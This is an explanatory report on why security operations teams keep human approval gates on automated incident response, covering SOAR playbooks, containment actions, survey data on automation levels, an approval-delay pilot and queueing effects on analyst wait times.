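# Why security operations teams kept humans in the loop for automated response

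## What a security operations center does and where automation enters

A security operations center (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts work through alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be malicious. When an alert points to a real attack, the analysts take response actions, which are changes to a system meant to stop the attack, such as disabling an account, cutting a laptop off from the network or blocking an address. Software has been able to take these actions automatically for about two decades, but in many organizations a person still has to approve them first.

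### One incident from start to finish

In a hypothetical attack made up of common steps, an employee in a company's accounts department follows a link in an email to a fake copy of the company's sign-in page and enters a password. That evening the attacker uses the password to sign in from abroad, opens a remote session on the employee's laptop and runs a program that collects the other passwords stored there.

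Both moves leave records. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, so an honest login is an event too. An incident is an event that actually or imminently jeopardizes information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy. The SOC has to find the incidents among the events.

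The records first reach a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the platform collects logs from across the network in one place and compares them with rules and with a baseline of normal activity. It also has to reconcile differences in format, since one device may store an address under "src_ip" and another under "sourceAddress", and their clocks may run in different time zones. The software does all this automatically once people have picked the logs and written the rules, which they then have to keep adjusting.

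The laptop runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity on that computer and can carry out response actions there. The software raises an alert when the password-collecting program starts. The SIEM finds the same account name in the foreign sign-in and links the two records, so the SOC gets one alert about a probable account theft instead of two weak hints.

An analyst investigates the alert. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes a SOC in which first-tier analysts sort alerts and pass serious cases to a second tier, which investigates and contains them. The analyst checks for innocent explanations, since the employee might be travelling and an administrator might be running a legitimate tool. Software can fetch most of the evidence. Microsoft's *Take response actions on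 a device* lists what its EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, collects from a Windows laptop on request, including running processes, network connections, scheduled tasks, programs that start automatically and the log of sign-ins. Software can also score the alert and open a ticket. The analyst phones the employee, who is at home and has not signed in to anything.

The next step is containment, the response actions that stop an attack from spreading before anyone repairs the damage. The analyst decides to disable the account and isolate the laptop.

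The decision to disable an account can be made in seconds, but carrying it out takes several steps, and the full effect can take an hour or more. Where a company keeps accounts both on its own servers and in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user on the company's servers, reset the password twice, disable the user in the cloud, revoke the user's refresh tokens and disable the user's registered devices. The second reset guards against attackers who reuse a stored, scrambled form of the old password. Tokens are digital passes that applications accept in place of a password. An access token lasts an hour by default, and a refresh token obtains the next one. Revoking the refresh token stops the renewals, but an attacker who holds a valid access token can keep working until it expires, unless the application supports a newer feature that cancels it early. Some applications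 also issue their own session passes, which Microsoft's account service cannot cancel.

Isolating the laptop takes one command. The EDR software cuts all of the laptop's network connections except its own link to the security service, so the analyst can continue to investigate. If the laptop is switched off, Defender retries the command for up to three days.

Software can take either action without an analyst. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software connects the SIEM, the EDR software, the firewall and other tools, and runs playbooks across them. A playbook is a written or coded sequence of steps for one type of alert. A playbook for stolen passwords could disable the account automatically after an alert, or it could stop at an approval gate until a person permits the next action. Some products need no playbook from the customer. For example, Microsoft Defender has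 a function called automatic attack disruption that disables accounts and contains devices during an attack without prior approval.

Once the attacker is shut out, the team deletes the program, checks whether other computers have it, gives the employee a new password and reconnects the laptop.

### What the response actions do to people and systems

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains a public catalogue of more than 100 actions for containing attackers and evicting them from a network, many of them variations on a few. Even the simple ones can be more or less severe. MITRE's *Credential Eviction*, part of a reference list of defensive techniques, distinguishes temporarily locking an account from revoking a credential, which permanently deletes it. The actions below come from Microsoft's documentation, CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077*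 (2025) and *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, by the security company Red Canary.

| Action | What it does | What the person or system affected experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Disable an account | The account can obtain no new tokens | The user cannot sign in; sessions already open may last a while |
| Revoke refresh tokens | Ends the silent renewal of sign-ins | The user has to sign in again |
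| Contain a user | Protected computers refuse the account's network logons and end its remote sessions | The account still exists, but cannot reach other machines in the ways attackers favor |
| Isolate a device | Cuts the device off from everything but the security service | The user loses the network and, on Windows, sees a notice; a milder version leaves Outlook and Teams working |
| Contain a device | Protected computers refuse to communicate with it | An unmanaged machine loses contact with its neighbors |
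| Restrict applications | Only programs with a Microsoft-issued signature run | Other software stops working and the user sees a notice |
| Quarantine a file | Stops the file and locks it away | A program closes and will not reopen |
| Block an address or domain | Bans it for the whole organization | Nobody can reach it, including anyone with a legitimate reason |
| Scan for malware | Runs an antivirus scan remotely | The computer may slow down; the scan uses at most half the processor by default |
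| Collect evidence | Copies system records for the analyst | Little or nothing |

Only the last two let the user keep working as before. Most of the others have an undo command, and when attack disruption contains a user, the containment expires automatically within five days.

The effect also depends on the target. Isolating the employee's laptop stops one person's work. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines on Microsoft's Hyper-V cuts off all of them, and containing a router can disconnect the machines behind it. Devices that reach the internet through a web proxy may fail to recover from full isolation. Microsoft supplies a script that forces the release of Windows devices that stop responding. In *Isolate Endpoints from Network CM0065*, CISA tells responders to weigh the operational impact before they isolate a critical machine, and advises organizations to keep backups or spare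 devices ready.

### Four things "automation" can mean

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a way to decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides the work into acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. In a SOC, these stages are gathering information, judging an alert, choosing a response and executing it.

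A team can automate any of these and leave the rest to people. In the example, software gathered the sign-in and laptop records and made an initial judgment that they were part of an attack. The analyst confirmed the judgment and chose two actions, which software carried out on the analyst's command.

Software carries out response actions such as isolating a laptop even when a person orders them, so the debate over automatic execution is about whether the command may go out before a person approves it. A person also makes the choice in an automated response, but does so earlier. Whoever wrote the playbook for stolen passwords chose the response to every later alert of that type, and an approval gate lets someone reconsider that choice for a particular employee at a particular time.

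Most disputes about automated response are about choosing and carrying out an action. For gathering and judging events, Nelson and colleagues firmly recommend in the NIST guidance that organizations rely on technical tools to filter events down to a number people can review, and use SIEM or SOAR software to correlate them. They list automatic containment only as something to consider. They also recommend that incident handlers be able to select and perform containment actions manually, "instead of or in addition to" the automated ones.

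Security teams kept humans in the loop for automated response because a mistaken response can do more harm than a mistaken alert. When a SIEM rule flags a legitimate login as suspicious, an analyst loses a few minutes, but if software then disables the account, the employee cannot work. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform could mistake normal behavior for an attack, isolate the system and disrupt a service. Microsoft acknowledges that security teams may hesitate to use automatic action because it can affect business operations. Automatic judgment can also do harm, because if software closes a real alert as a false positive, nobody acts on it and the attacker stays in.

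### In the loop, on the loop and the levels between

With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves, so the analyst gets a request to isolate the employee's laptop. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or undo the action. The analyst then gets a notice that the laptop is already offline, along with a button to release it. Microsoft's attack disruption works this way. It marks the incident with a yellow banner, and the security team can reverse what it did.

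Asking an analyst to approve a response and notifying one afterward differ most when no analyst is watching. If the system waits for approval, the attacker can continue until someone answers. If it acts first, the employee stays cut off, perhaps for no reason, until someone reads the notice.

Mohsin and colleagues place these arrangements on a five-level scale, which they adapted from the car industry's six levels of automated driving. Each level has an approximate autonomy score, A, between 0 and 1.

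| Level | A | What the software does | What the analysts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | about 0 | Stores logs | Read the logs, link events and carry out each response individually |
| 1, assisted | 0.2–0.4 | Scores alerts and recommends actions | Review the serious alerts and decide, for example to reset a password |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | Starts a response, then waits before critical steps | Approve or reject, for example the isolation of a critical server |
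| 3, conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates computers | Supervise, and step in when the software flags uncertainty or a new kind of attack |
| 4, fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | Handles the incident through to recovery and updates its own detection models | Audit, and set policy |

Mohsin and colleagues put "Human-in-the-Loop" in the heading of Level 3, but the analysts they describe there are on the loop, watching a system that acts first. Elsewhere they count Level 2 as on the loop, although critical actions at that level wait for explicit approval. If the test is whether the action waits for a person, Level 2 is in the loop and Level 3 is on the loop. Starting at Level 1 of the framework, AI agents, including ones built on large language models, help analysts sort alerts. From Level 3, they run playbooks for low-risk incidents without waiting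 for approval.

The score comes from a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system, each between 0 and 1. The two λs are weights. Human involvement is H = 1 − A. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty.

In a made-up example with both weights and trust at 0.5, isolating the employee's laptop (complexity 0.4, risk 0.6) scores 0.75, which is Level 3. Isolating a critical server (complexity 0.8, risk 1) scores 0.55, which is Level 2 and requires approval. Both results match the examples in the table. But raising trust to 0.9 gives the server a score of 0.91, which is in the fully autonomous range even though its risk is still at the maximum, so enough trust can cancel any amount of risk. The formula can also give results outside its own scale. For example, A is −1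 when both weights, complexity and risk are 1 and trust is 0. The formula is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the score than for calculating one.

The scores that Mohsin and colleagues assign to tasks vary widely within one SOC. Blocking a known malicious address scores 0.8 to 1.0, sorting phishing emails with human review scores 0.4 to 0.7, and investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw scores 0.1 to 0.3. The team in the example could let software block the attacker's address immediately, require an analyst's approval before the software isolates the laptop, and let only analysts act on an administrator's account.

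## How automated response spread and how far it was allowed to act

The first network tools for detecting intruders could only warn. An intrusion detection system (IDS), such as the open-source program Snort (released in 1998), examines a copy of the network's traffic and raises an alert when part of it matches a known attack. By then the original traffic has usually reached its target, so people have to stop the attack by other means.

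In the early 2000s vendors began to sell intrusion prevention systems (IPS), which sit in the path of network traffic and can drop an attack before it reaches its target. People could not approve each block, because traffic could not be held while someone read an alert. Administrators instead decided in advance which rules could block traffic. A bad blocking rule cuts off legitimate users, so vendors also offered a monitoring mode, which lets everything through and records what the system would have blocked. Administrators used this mode to test new rules, and organizations that were afraid of blocking customers often stayed in it, using an expensive system only for detection.

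Other tools could also respond automatically. According to the *2020 SANS Automation and Integration Survey* (Murdoch, 2020), a report for the security training company SANS Institute, the first SIEM platforms appeared in the mid-2000s and could already run scripts in response to events. Network access control systems checked a computer's security settings when it connected and acted on the result.

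### SOAR and autonomous response

Gartner, a research company whose market categories influence what businesses buy, coined the term SOAR in 2015. The *2019 SANS Automation & Integration Survey* (Filkins, 2019) reports that the letters first stood for "security operations, analytics and reporting", and that the industry later replaced "reporting" with "response".

Large vendors soon bought the start-ups. IBM bought Resilient Systems in 2016, Splunk bought Phantom in 2018, Palo Alto Networks bought Demisto in 2019 and Google bought Siemplify in 2022. In 2017 Microsoft bought Hexadite, whose software investigated and cleaned up infected computers, and it later made full automation the default for new customers of its endpoint product. Many customers then got their playbooks as part of a larger suite from the vendor that supplied their SIEM or EDR software.

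A SOAR playbook does only what someone wrote into it, while autonomous-response products let the software choose the action. The British company Darktrace began selling one, called Antigena, in the later 2010s. It models how each device normally behaves and can block connections that depart from that behavior, so the customer does not have to write a playbook for each kind of attack. Although Darktrace sold the product on its autonomy, it also included a human confirmation mode, in which the software proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. A customer could require confirmation during office hours and let the software act alone at night, when nobody was there to respond.

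By 2024 SOAR was in decline as a separate product. The security services company Lumifi reports that on June 17, 2024 Gartner placed SOAR at the bottom of the "Trough of Disillusionment", the low point on its chart of how expectations for a technology rise and fall. Torq's *Gartner Says "SOAR Is Obsolete" in ITSM Hype Cycle* quotes Gartner's complaint that SOAR needs continual development work, like other software, and that clients struggle to justify the expense. Torq sells a competing kind of automation, so it had an interest in publicizing SOAR's decline.

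Use of SOAR platforms barely changed between 2024 and 2025. The *SANS 2024 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2024) found that 61% of respondents used them to respond to threats, and the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found 62%. Customers may have stopped buying SOAR separately but kept using it inside larger products. Google, which sponsored the 2024 survey, advertised a security platform with ready-made playbooks built in at the back of the report.

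### How much response was automated

Most of the evidence on how far organizations automated response comes from surveys in which security staff describe their own employers. Filkins surveyed 218 professionals, mostly in North America, and Murdoch surveyed 520 a year later. Palo Alto Networks (2020) commissioned Forrester Consulting to conduct the survey for *The State of SOAR Report, 2020*, and says it covered over 300 security professionals. The survey excluded organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees and those that fully outsourced their security. Lemon had almost 400 respondents in 2024 and, judging by the counts and percentages in the 2025 report, about 300 a year later.

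| Survey | What respondents described | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filkins, 2019 | Overall level of security automation | None 12%, low 46%, medium 34%, high 5% |
| Murdoch, 2020 | Overall level of security automation | None 5%, low 44%, medium 38%, high 9% |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2020 | How they carry out incident response | No playbooks 6%, manual 23%, mixed 53%, automated 18% |
| Lemon, 2024 | How they respond to detected threats | Manual 23%, semi-automated 68%, fully automated 8% |
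| Lemon, 2024 | Whether they have integrated automated response | No 15%, partially 64%, fully 16% |
| Lemon, 2025 | Whether they have integrated automated response | No 15%, partially 66%, fully 13% |

In every row, fewer than a fifth of respondents are in the top category, but the questions differ too much for the rows to form a trend. The 2019 and 2020 SANS questions cover all security automation, not just response.

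Filkins also asked about particular activities in the 2019 survey. For monitoring and detection, 62% of respondents reported medium or high automation and 8% did the work by hand. For remediation, which means repairing damage and removing the attacker, 32% reported medium or high automation and 35% worked by hand. About 46% were still planning their response automation, while the same share already had automated detection in operation. Filkins cautions that automated remediation carries risks "that not every organization can safely take", and suggests that software notify people and gather the necessary approvals.

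Murdoch is the only source here that defines the levels of automation. Low automation means a single task, such as a script that looks up an account. Medium automation supports a decision by collecting data through a workflow. High automation means systems that act on their own and send a message if something goes wrong. The share of respondents reporting high automation rose from 5% to 9% in a year, though some of the rise may come from a change in who answered, since the 2020 sample had fewer small companies and more very large ones. When Murdoch asked specifically about processing incidents, 10% reported high automation.

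High automation in that sense also includes actions unrelated to an attack. Murdoch gives the example of an identity system that reads the personnel database and disables an employee's accounts the moment the job ends. A SOC that disables an account to contain an intruder usually has weaker evidence, because an alert about a strange login is a much less reliable sign of an intrusion than a personnel record is of a departure.

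The Palo Alto Networks survey suggests that teams adopted playbooks quickly. Demisto's *State of SOAR Report 2019* found that about 52% of respondents used automated playbooks or a mix of automated and manual ones. A year earlier, over half of Demisto's respondents had said that they had no set processes or rarely updated the ones they had. By 2020 the share using automated or mixed playbooks was 71%, in a sample of larger organizations. Those respondents estimated that, on average, 44.7% of their incident response processes were automated.

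That average includes a lot of work that changes nothing on the network. Half of the 2020 respondents had automated the collection of data from several sources, while 37% had automated running security tools remotely during an investigation and 49% did it manually. In its summary of an earlier report in the series, Palo Alto Networks wrote that around 60% had to make updates and blocks by hand in different products. About 61% of respondents with SOAR software did not have to. But only 22% of the 2020 respondents used SOAR, and only 7% had used it for two years or more.

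### What 64, 16 and 68 percent measured

*Top SOAR Playbook Use Cases* (Martin, 2026), an article for the security company Prophet Security, reports that in the 2024 SANS survey, 64% of organizations were integrating automated response, 16% had fully automated it and 68% called their response semi-automatic. Martin concludes that almost everyone is automating but almost nobody will take the human out of the loop.

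The figures are accurate but come from two different questions. The first was "How do you currently respond to detected cyber threats?" Semi-automated systems were the answer for 68% of respondents, manual intervention for 23% and fully automated systems for 8%. The second, as Lemon printed it in the 2025 edition, was "Have you integrated automated response mechanisms in your operations?" In 2024, 64% said partially, 16% said fully, 15% said not at all and 5% were unsure.

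A company can fully integrate automated response without letting it act alone. It might connect every laptop and server to software that can isolate them, but still require an analyst to approve each isolation. Its security manager could then truthfully answer "yes, fully" to the question about integration and "semi-automated" to the question about response. The totals suggest this was common. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of the 16% who had fully integrated automated response did not describe their response as fully automated, because only 8% of all respondents did. The confusion between integration and full automation started in Lemon's executive summary, which describes the 16% as having fully automated their response processes.

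Therefore, 8% is a better estimate than 16% for the share of organizations whose response ran without people. The 68% is harder to interpret because Lemon did not define "semi-automated". The term could describe a SOC where software isolates laptops by itself but leaves servers to analysts, one where every action needs an analyst's approval, or one where an analyst makes every decision and then clicks a button to carry it out. The first kind of SOC has already taken humans out of the loop for isolating laptops, so Martin's conclusion may be right, but these figures cannot establish it.

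Response speed gives a rough check. In 2024, 8% of respondents said they typically began to scope and contain a confirmed threat within seconds, and 41% said within minutes. In 2025, 3% answered "within seconds", far below the 13% who had fully integrated automated response. Since the question was about confirmed threats, these response times may exclude any time an analyst spent confirming the alert.

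Commentators have read more into the fall in full integration from 16% to 13% than the data support. Even with random samples of these sizes, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four. Lemon suggests that the decline reflects caution about false positives and business impact. A year earlier, in a SANS Institute announcement, Lemon had said that incomplete automation was a sign of budget constraints and a need for skilled staff. Both explanations are plausible, but the question about integration did not cover reasons. The security vendor OPSWAT treated the 13% as a measure of trust, writing that "only a fraction trust fully automated response", but the question did not cover trust either.

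An organization's size affected its use of automated response more than the year did. Lemon found in 2025 that smaller organizations made up most of the 15% with no automated response, while at least 24% of large enterprises reported full integration. This suggests that a shortage of engineers limited automation more than caution did. Large companies have more engineers, but they also have more to lose from a mistaken action because they run more systems and employ more people, so they would probably have lagged if caution were the main limit.

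The 2026 surveys do not update these figures. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers 444 practitioners and, separately, 69 executives, but does not report how much of their response was automated. The executives most often named a lack of visibility across the enterprise (24%) as the single biggest barrier to making full use of the SOC, followed by a lack of automation and a lack of skilled staff. In a survey about attacks on user accounts and other identities, the SANS Institute (2026) found that 68% of organizations detect such attacks within 24 hours but only 55% contain them in that time. The next edition of Lemon's survey, the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 Detection and Response Survey Report* (2026), is due on December 9, 2026.

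### Who answered and who paid

These surveys count respondents rather than response actions, so a company whose software deletes thousands of phishing emails a day without approval may give the same answer as one whose software isolates a laptop once a month after an analyst agrees. The surveys also don't record how often an approver rejected an action or how often an automatic action affected the wrong target. A team could learn all of this from its own SOAR and EDR logs.

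Respondents may also know less about their employer's systems than the percentages imply. In Lemon's 2024 survey, 22% were unsure whether their organization used machine learning to detect threats. Analysts and security directors may describe the same SOC differently. Crowley found a similar gap on staffing, where 59% of executives but 32% of practitioners said that management pays close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff.

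The survey samples probably overstate how common the tools are, because people who take a survey on detection and response are likely to work at places that invest in it. Over 60% of Lemon's respondents used SOAR platforms, but Schmidt, an analyst at Gartner, writes that most end-user organizations do not run dedicated automation tools.

Vendors paid for most of this research. ThreatConnect, DomainTools, Google Cloud and Rapid7, which all sell security products, sponsored SANS surveys. The SANS Institute's *2024 Detection & Response Survey* (2024), a brochure for prospective sponsors, offers them content for their sales and marketing teams and co-ownership rights to it. The SANS Institute's *2024 State of Security Automation* (2024) advertises an event where SANS presented its 2024 automation survey and attendees could join a hands-on session with Palo Alto Networks' SOAR product.

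The figures may still be accurate, and the greater risk is in what the surveys ask and how the reports describe the answers. Automation vendors benefit when manual work looks like a problem, and Palo Alto Networks writes that the 44.7% average "may seem high, but is not enough", without saying what would be enough. The same report states that 79% of experienced SOAR users found their processes more defined, a result based on 19 people. It also states that 45% of SOC teams use SOAR for detection and response, but only 22% of respondents used SOAR at all, so the 45% seems to be a share of those users.

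### Unfinished automation or deliberate control

A person may approve or carry out a response because the organization wants human judgment, or because nobody has built the automation yet. The obstacles that respondents named mostly support the second explanation.

In the SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), about 68% of respondents named the engineering effort to deploy and maintain automation as the most challenging attribute of SOAR. (This figure is unrelated to the 68% who called their response semi-automated.) Software costs followed at 48%, and immature or poorly defined processes at 40%. Respondents also gave reasons for not automating: 42% cited a lack of budget, 41% a lack of technical skills and 29% a lack of management support.

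The work of building a playbook is easy to underestimate. A playbook for shutting down a stolen account has to read the alert from one product, look up the employee in another, disable the account in a third and open a ticket in a fourth. Someone has to write each connection and repair it when a vendor changes its product. About 59% of organizations in the SANS survey used more than ten security tools in their SOC. The steps can also be hard to write down, because many teams have never agreed on them. In Palo Alto Networks' *The State of Security Automation* (2022), half of the respondents gave "Not sure where to start" as the biggest barrier.

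Most SOCs have few people to do this work. The *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock and that the most common size is two to ten people. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even before holidays. A team of ten that covers its own nights can have about two people on duty at a time, which leaves little time for software development. Some teams outsource the night shift, but then their playbooks have to work across two organizations.

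Teams therefore automated what was easiest to specify. In the 2024 SANS automation survey, 52% had automated their response to phishing, 43% the management of software vulnerabilities and 42% the collection of background data on alerts. Martin cites Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research company Forrester, as saying that teams often implement no more than five to ten playbooks in their first several years. Teams aimed to automate much more than this. About 45% of organizations in the SANS survey wanted to automate at least half of their incident response, and another 35% at least three-quarters.

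Respondents to other surveys made similar complaints. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2024 SOC Survey* (2024), 71 of 388 respondents named a lack of automation and orchestration as their biggest barrier, more than chose any other answer. Murdoch asked organizations with no plans to automate for their reasons. Only about 25 people gave one, of whom 29% cited budget, 18% other priorities and 14% a lack of skills. Of Lemon's 2025 respondents, 56% reported skill gaps as a challenge in responding to threats, 55% reported coordination between teams and 52% reported a lack of automation.

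However, neither survey listed the possibility that the software would isolate the wrong machine or lock out the wrong person. Lemon offered respondents skill gaps, coordination, response time, lack of automation, insufficient tools, legal requirements and "other". Filkins asked about the potential risks of security automation and offered budget, resources, integration problems and a few more. Respondents who kept an approval gate for fear of a mistake had no obvious answer to choose, so the surveys are bound to make engineering and money look more important than that fear.

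Martin, who worked for a large company that monitored customers' systems for them and owned an early SOAR platform, describes some of what the surveys left out. The company's customers wanted automated response actions, but "almost nobody wanted them autonomous". Every customer had an approval process, and the more sophisticated ones used a different process for important machines than for ordinary ones. Customers often asked first for a containment playbook with an approval step, even though they hoped to use it rarely, because it showed their organization that the response would be fast when it mattered. This is one person's recollection, and Martin now works for a company that sells AI agents for investigating alerts. It still counts against the engineering explanation, because these customers already had playbooks that could isolate a machine the instant someone agreed, and removing the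 approval step would have taken far less work than building the rest.

Engineering effort explains manual response better than it explains approval gates. The 23% who responded manually in 2024 include teams that never built the automation, and half of all respondents still connected to systems and typed commands by hand for at least some of their work. A team that builds a containment playbook but stops it before the last step has chosen not to let it finish automatically.

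A team that wants software to isolate ordinary laptops but never a hospital's medication server needs an accurate list of which machines are which. Without one, the software cannot distinguish them, so the team has to ask an analyst. The work of building and maintaining that list may be unfinished: in Filkins's survey, only 11% of respondents reported a high level of automation in keeping their equipment inventory.

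## How an approval gate works and how much delay it adds

An approval gate is easy to add, since the playbook only has to open a ticket and wait for an answer, but the wait can take up nearly all of the response time. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) measured this wait in a 2018 pilot at three financial institutions. It ran the pilot with FS-ISAC, the center through which financial firms share information about attacks. *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) describes the playbook and the timings. IACD, or Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense, is APL's framework for security automation.

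### A gated playbook, step by step

The pilot's playbooks handled indicators of compromise, which are pieces of data, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint, that someone has linked to an attack. Suppose another bank reports that attackers are controlling infected computers from a certain address. In Frick's generic example, the playbook then runs as follows:

1. The address arrives through FS-ISAC's feed and triggers the playbook.
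2. The software looks for the address on the institution's own lists. It ignores an address on the allow list, which holds trusted addresses. For one on the block list, it verifies that the block is in place.
3. If the address is on neither list, the software asks other services for its reputation. Security teams call this step enrichment.
4. The software searches the last 30 days of logs for workstations and servers that connected to the address.
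5. It opens a ticket that summarizes the address, its reputation scores and how many machines contacted it.
6. An analyst reads the ticket and sends back a course of action.
7. The software carries out the action, for example by blocking the address, and closes the ticket.

Only step 6 needs a person. The approver sees a summary, which is enough when the address has a terrible reputation and no machine has ever contacted it. If forty machines contact it every day, the approver has to find out whether they are infected or the address belongs to a supplier, and the ticket may not contain the answer.

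Frick's workflow has no step for a ticket that nobody answers, so the address stays unblocked until someone reads the ticket. A playbook's author can set a deadline and choose what happens when it passes. The software can drop the request, which does nothing to stop the attacker, or pass it to another person, who may be just as busy. It can also take the action without approval. In that case, the person has until the deadline to veto the action and is on the loop once it passes.

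The gate can also go at other points in a workflow. Some of the pilot's workflows automatically blocked every address that no machine in the institution had contacted, since such a block was unlikely to interrupt anyone's work. Others asked a person at each critical decision. A gate can also come after the action, if a person has to review the ticket before it closes. IACD's *Shareable Automation and Orchestration Workflows* (2020) offers several versions of many of its workflows, so that organizations with different rules and risk tolerances can choose how much to automate.

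### The financial-sector pilot

None of the three institutions had used security automation before. From October 2017 to January 2018, the project team interviewed staff and observed how they handled shared indicators. It then designed the playbooks and ran them on the institutions' networks from April to September 2018.

FS-ISAC's end of the process had no gate. Software there read the indicators that members emailed in, scored each one from 0 to 3 according to how many sources corroborated it, and published it. Frick compared the time per indicator with that of the existing manual process:

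| Stage | Manual process | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Score and publish the indicator | 5 h 49 min | 1 min |
| Start the response at the institution | 4 h | 3 min |
| Approve, carry out the response and close the ticket | 10 min | 3 h 3 min |
| Total | 9 h 59 min | 3 h 7 min |

The pilot cut total response time by more than two-thirds, even though its last stage took 18 times as long as in the manual process. That stage made up about 98% of the pilot's total, and Frick attributes the delay to tickets queued for a person. If analysts had finished it in ten minutes, as they did before the pilot, the whole response would have taken about 14 minutes.

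The analysts had probably not slowed down, but the wait for a person had moved from the middle stage to the last one. In the manual process, four hours passed before the institution started its response, and for most of that time, probably nobody had picked up the indicator. Once someone did, they could finish within ten minutes. In the pilot, software started immediately and did its part in three minutes, so the indicator reached the analysts early and waited there. The two stages together had become about an hour shorter.

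The three hours may overstate how long the attackers' addresses stayed unblocked. The last stage includes closing the ticket, which could have happened hours after a workflow blocked an address automatically. Frick reports one average for all the workflows, so the time to block an address cannot be separated from the time to close the ticket. The totals are also approximate, because the table adds publishing times, which Frick elsewhere gives as medians, to averages.

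APL has also reported how fast a response can be when nobody has to answer a ticket. According to its press release about the same framework, responses that people had approved in advance took as little as one second. APL's later pilot with state governments cut the time to block a threat from about three days to under three minutes. Frick lists "humans in more loops" among the first things to break when a team scales up its automation, and advises teams to build playbooks so that the human step is easy to remove as they grow more comfortable.

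### Why the wait grows so quickly

A queue forms even when an analyst has enough time for all the work, because requests arrive unevenly. Suppose that one analyst needs ten minutes for an average request and can therefore handle six an hour. In the standard textbook model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait before the analyst opens a request is

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

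S is the average handling time and ρ is the workload, meaning the share of the analyst's time that the requests take up.

| Requests per hour | Workload | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 min |
| 4.8 | 80% | 40 min |
| 5.4 | 90% | 1 h 30 min |
| 5.7 | 95% | 3 h 10 min |
| 5.94 | 99% | 16 h 30 min |

Going from 4.8 to 5.7 requests an hour adds 19% to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long, because an analyst can clear a backlog only in spare time, which is the 1 − ρ in the formula. If three extra requests arrive together, an analyst who normally gets 4.8 an hour can handle 1.2 more an hour and catches up in two and a half hours. At 5.7 an hour, the analyst can handle only 0.3 more, so catching up takes ten hours, and everything that arrives in the meantime waits longer. At 100% utilization, the queue grows without limit.

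If each approval in the pilot took ten minutes of actual work, Frick's three-hour average delay would fit an analyst who was about 95% busy. It would also fit analysts who had plenty of time but worked 12 hours a day. If requests arrived evenly around the clock, half would come in while nobody was there and wait six hours on average, making the overall average three hours. An overloaded team needs more people or fewer requests, while a team with no night coverage needs someone on the night shift.

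In the model, adding a second analyst cuts the wait at 5.7 requests an hour from 3 hours 10 minutes to about 3 minutes. If one analyst handles urgent requests first and they take up a tenth of the analyst's time, they wait about 11 minutes on average, even when the analyst is busy 95% of the time. The pilot's tickets were mostly warnings about attacks seen elsewhere, so its three hours are a poor forecast of how long a SOC would take to approve isolating a laptop during an attack on its own network.

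### What playbooks do to the analyst's work

The wait also depends on how long each request takes to handle. At 5.7 requests an hour, cutting the handling time from ten minutes to eight reduces the average wait from 190 minutes to about 25, without removing the gate. SOAR vendors promise time savings of this kind. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022) reports the first hands-on user study of whether their products deliver them.

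The study, led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the final round of a US Navy competition with a $750,000 prize. The researchers built a network of about 50 virtual machines with a full set of security tools, and six vendors each had 13 business days to prepare and install their SOAR product. The 24 participants, 21 of them from four Navy SOCs, judged whether an intrusion alert was real and which machines it affected, sorted suspicious files, analyzed malware, and wrote reports on suspicious addresses. In each of 68 tests, one participant worked with one product or none. The researchers recorded how long each investigation took and how often the participant switched windows, graded the resulting tickets against a model answer, and asked participants for their opinions.

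Four of the six products clearly reduced both the time and the window switching, and the other two did about as well as no SOAR. The largest gain came in sorting suspicious files, which took about 15 minutes by hand but was almost instantaneous with SOAR because software could do every step: fetch the file, look up its score, classify it as harmless, suspicious or malicious, and send the EDR software instructions for handling it.

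However, all six products produced worse tickets than participants who filled them in by hand. The software filled in some fields in one investigation and left them empty in the next. The approver at an approval gate relies on the ticket, so if it is incomplete, they can either decide on thin evidence or look up the rest, which takes time. In the queueing example, one extra minute per request at 5.4 requests an hour raises the workload from 90% to 99% of capacity and the average wait from an hour and a half to 18 hours.

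The software can also finish a playbook and give a wrong result. When the researchers cut the internet connection, one of the six products completed its playbook and warned about the lookups that had failed. Three stalled, and a cloud-based one could not start. The sixth finished but produced an incorrect result.

In a survey before they tested the products, analysts wanted automation more than any other feature, but afterward several worried that there was too much of it. One asked for "a double check option" in case the automation made an error, and wanted people to review tickets before they were closed. Participants praised the fastest product for its automation but also complained that it automated too much. The product they liked best was mediocre on speed and poor on tickets. The senior analysts preferred a semi-automated process that does the routine steps and stops where an investigation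 needs human attention.

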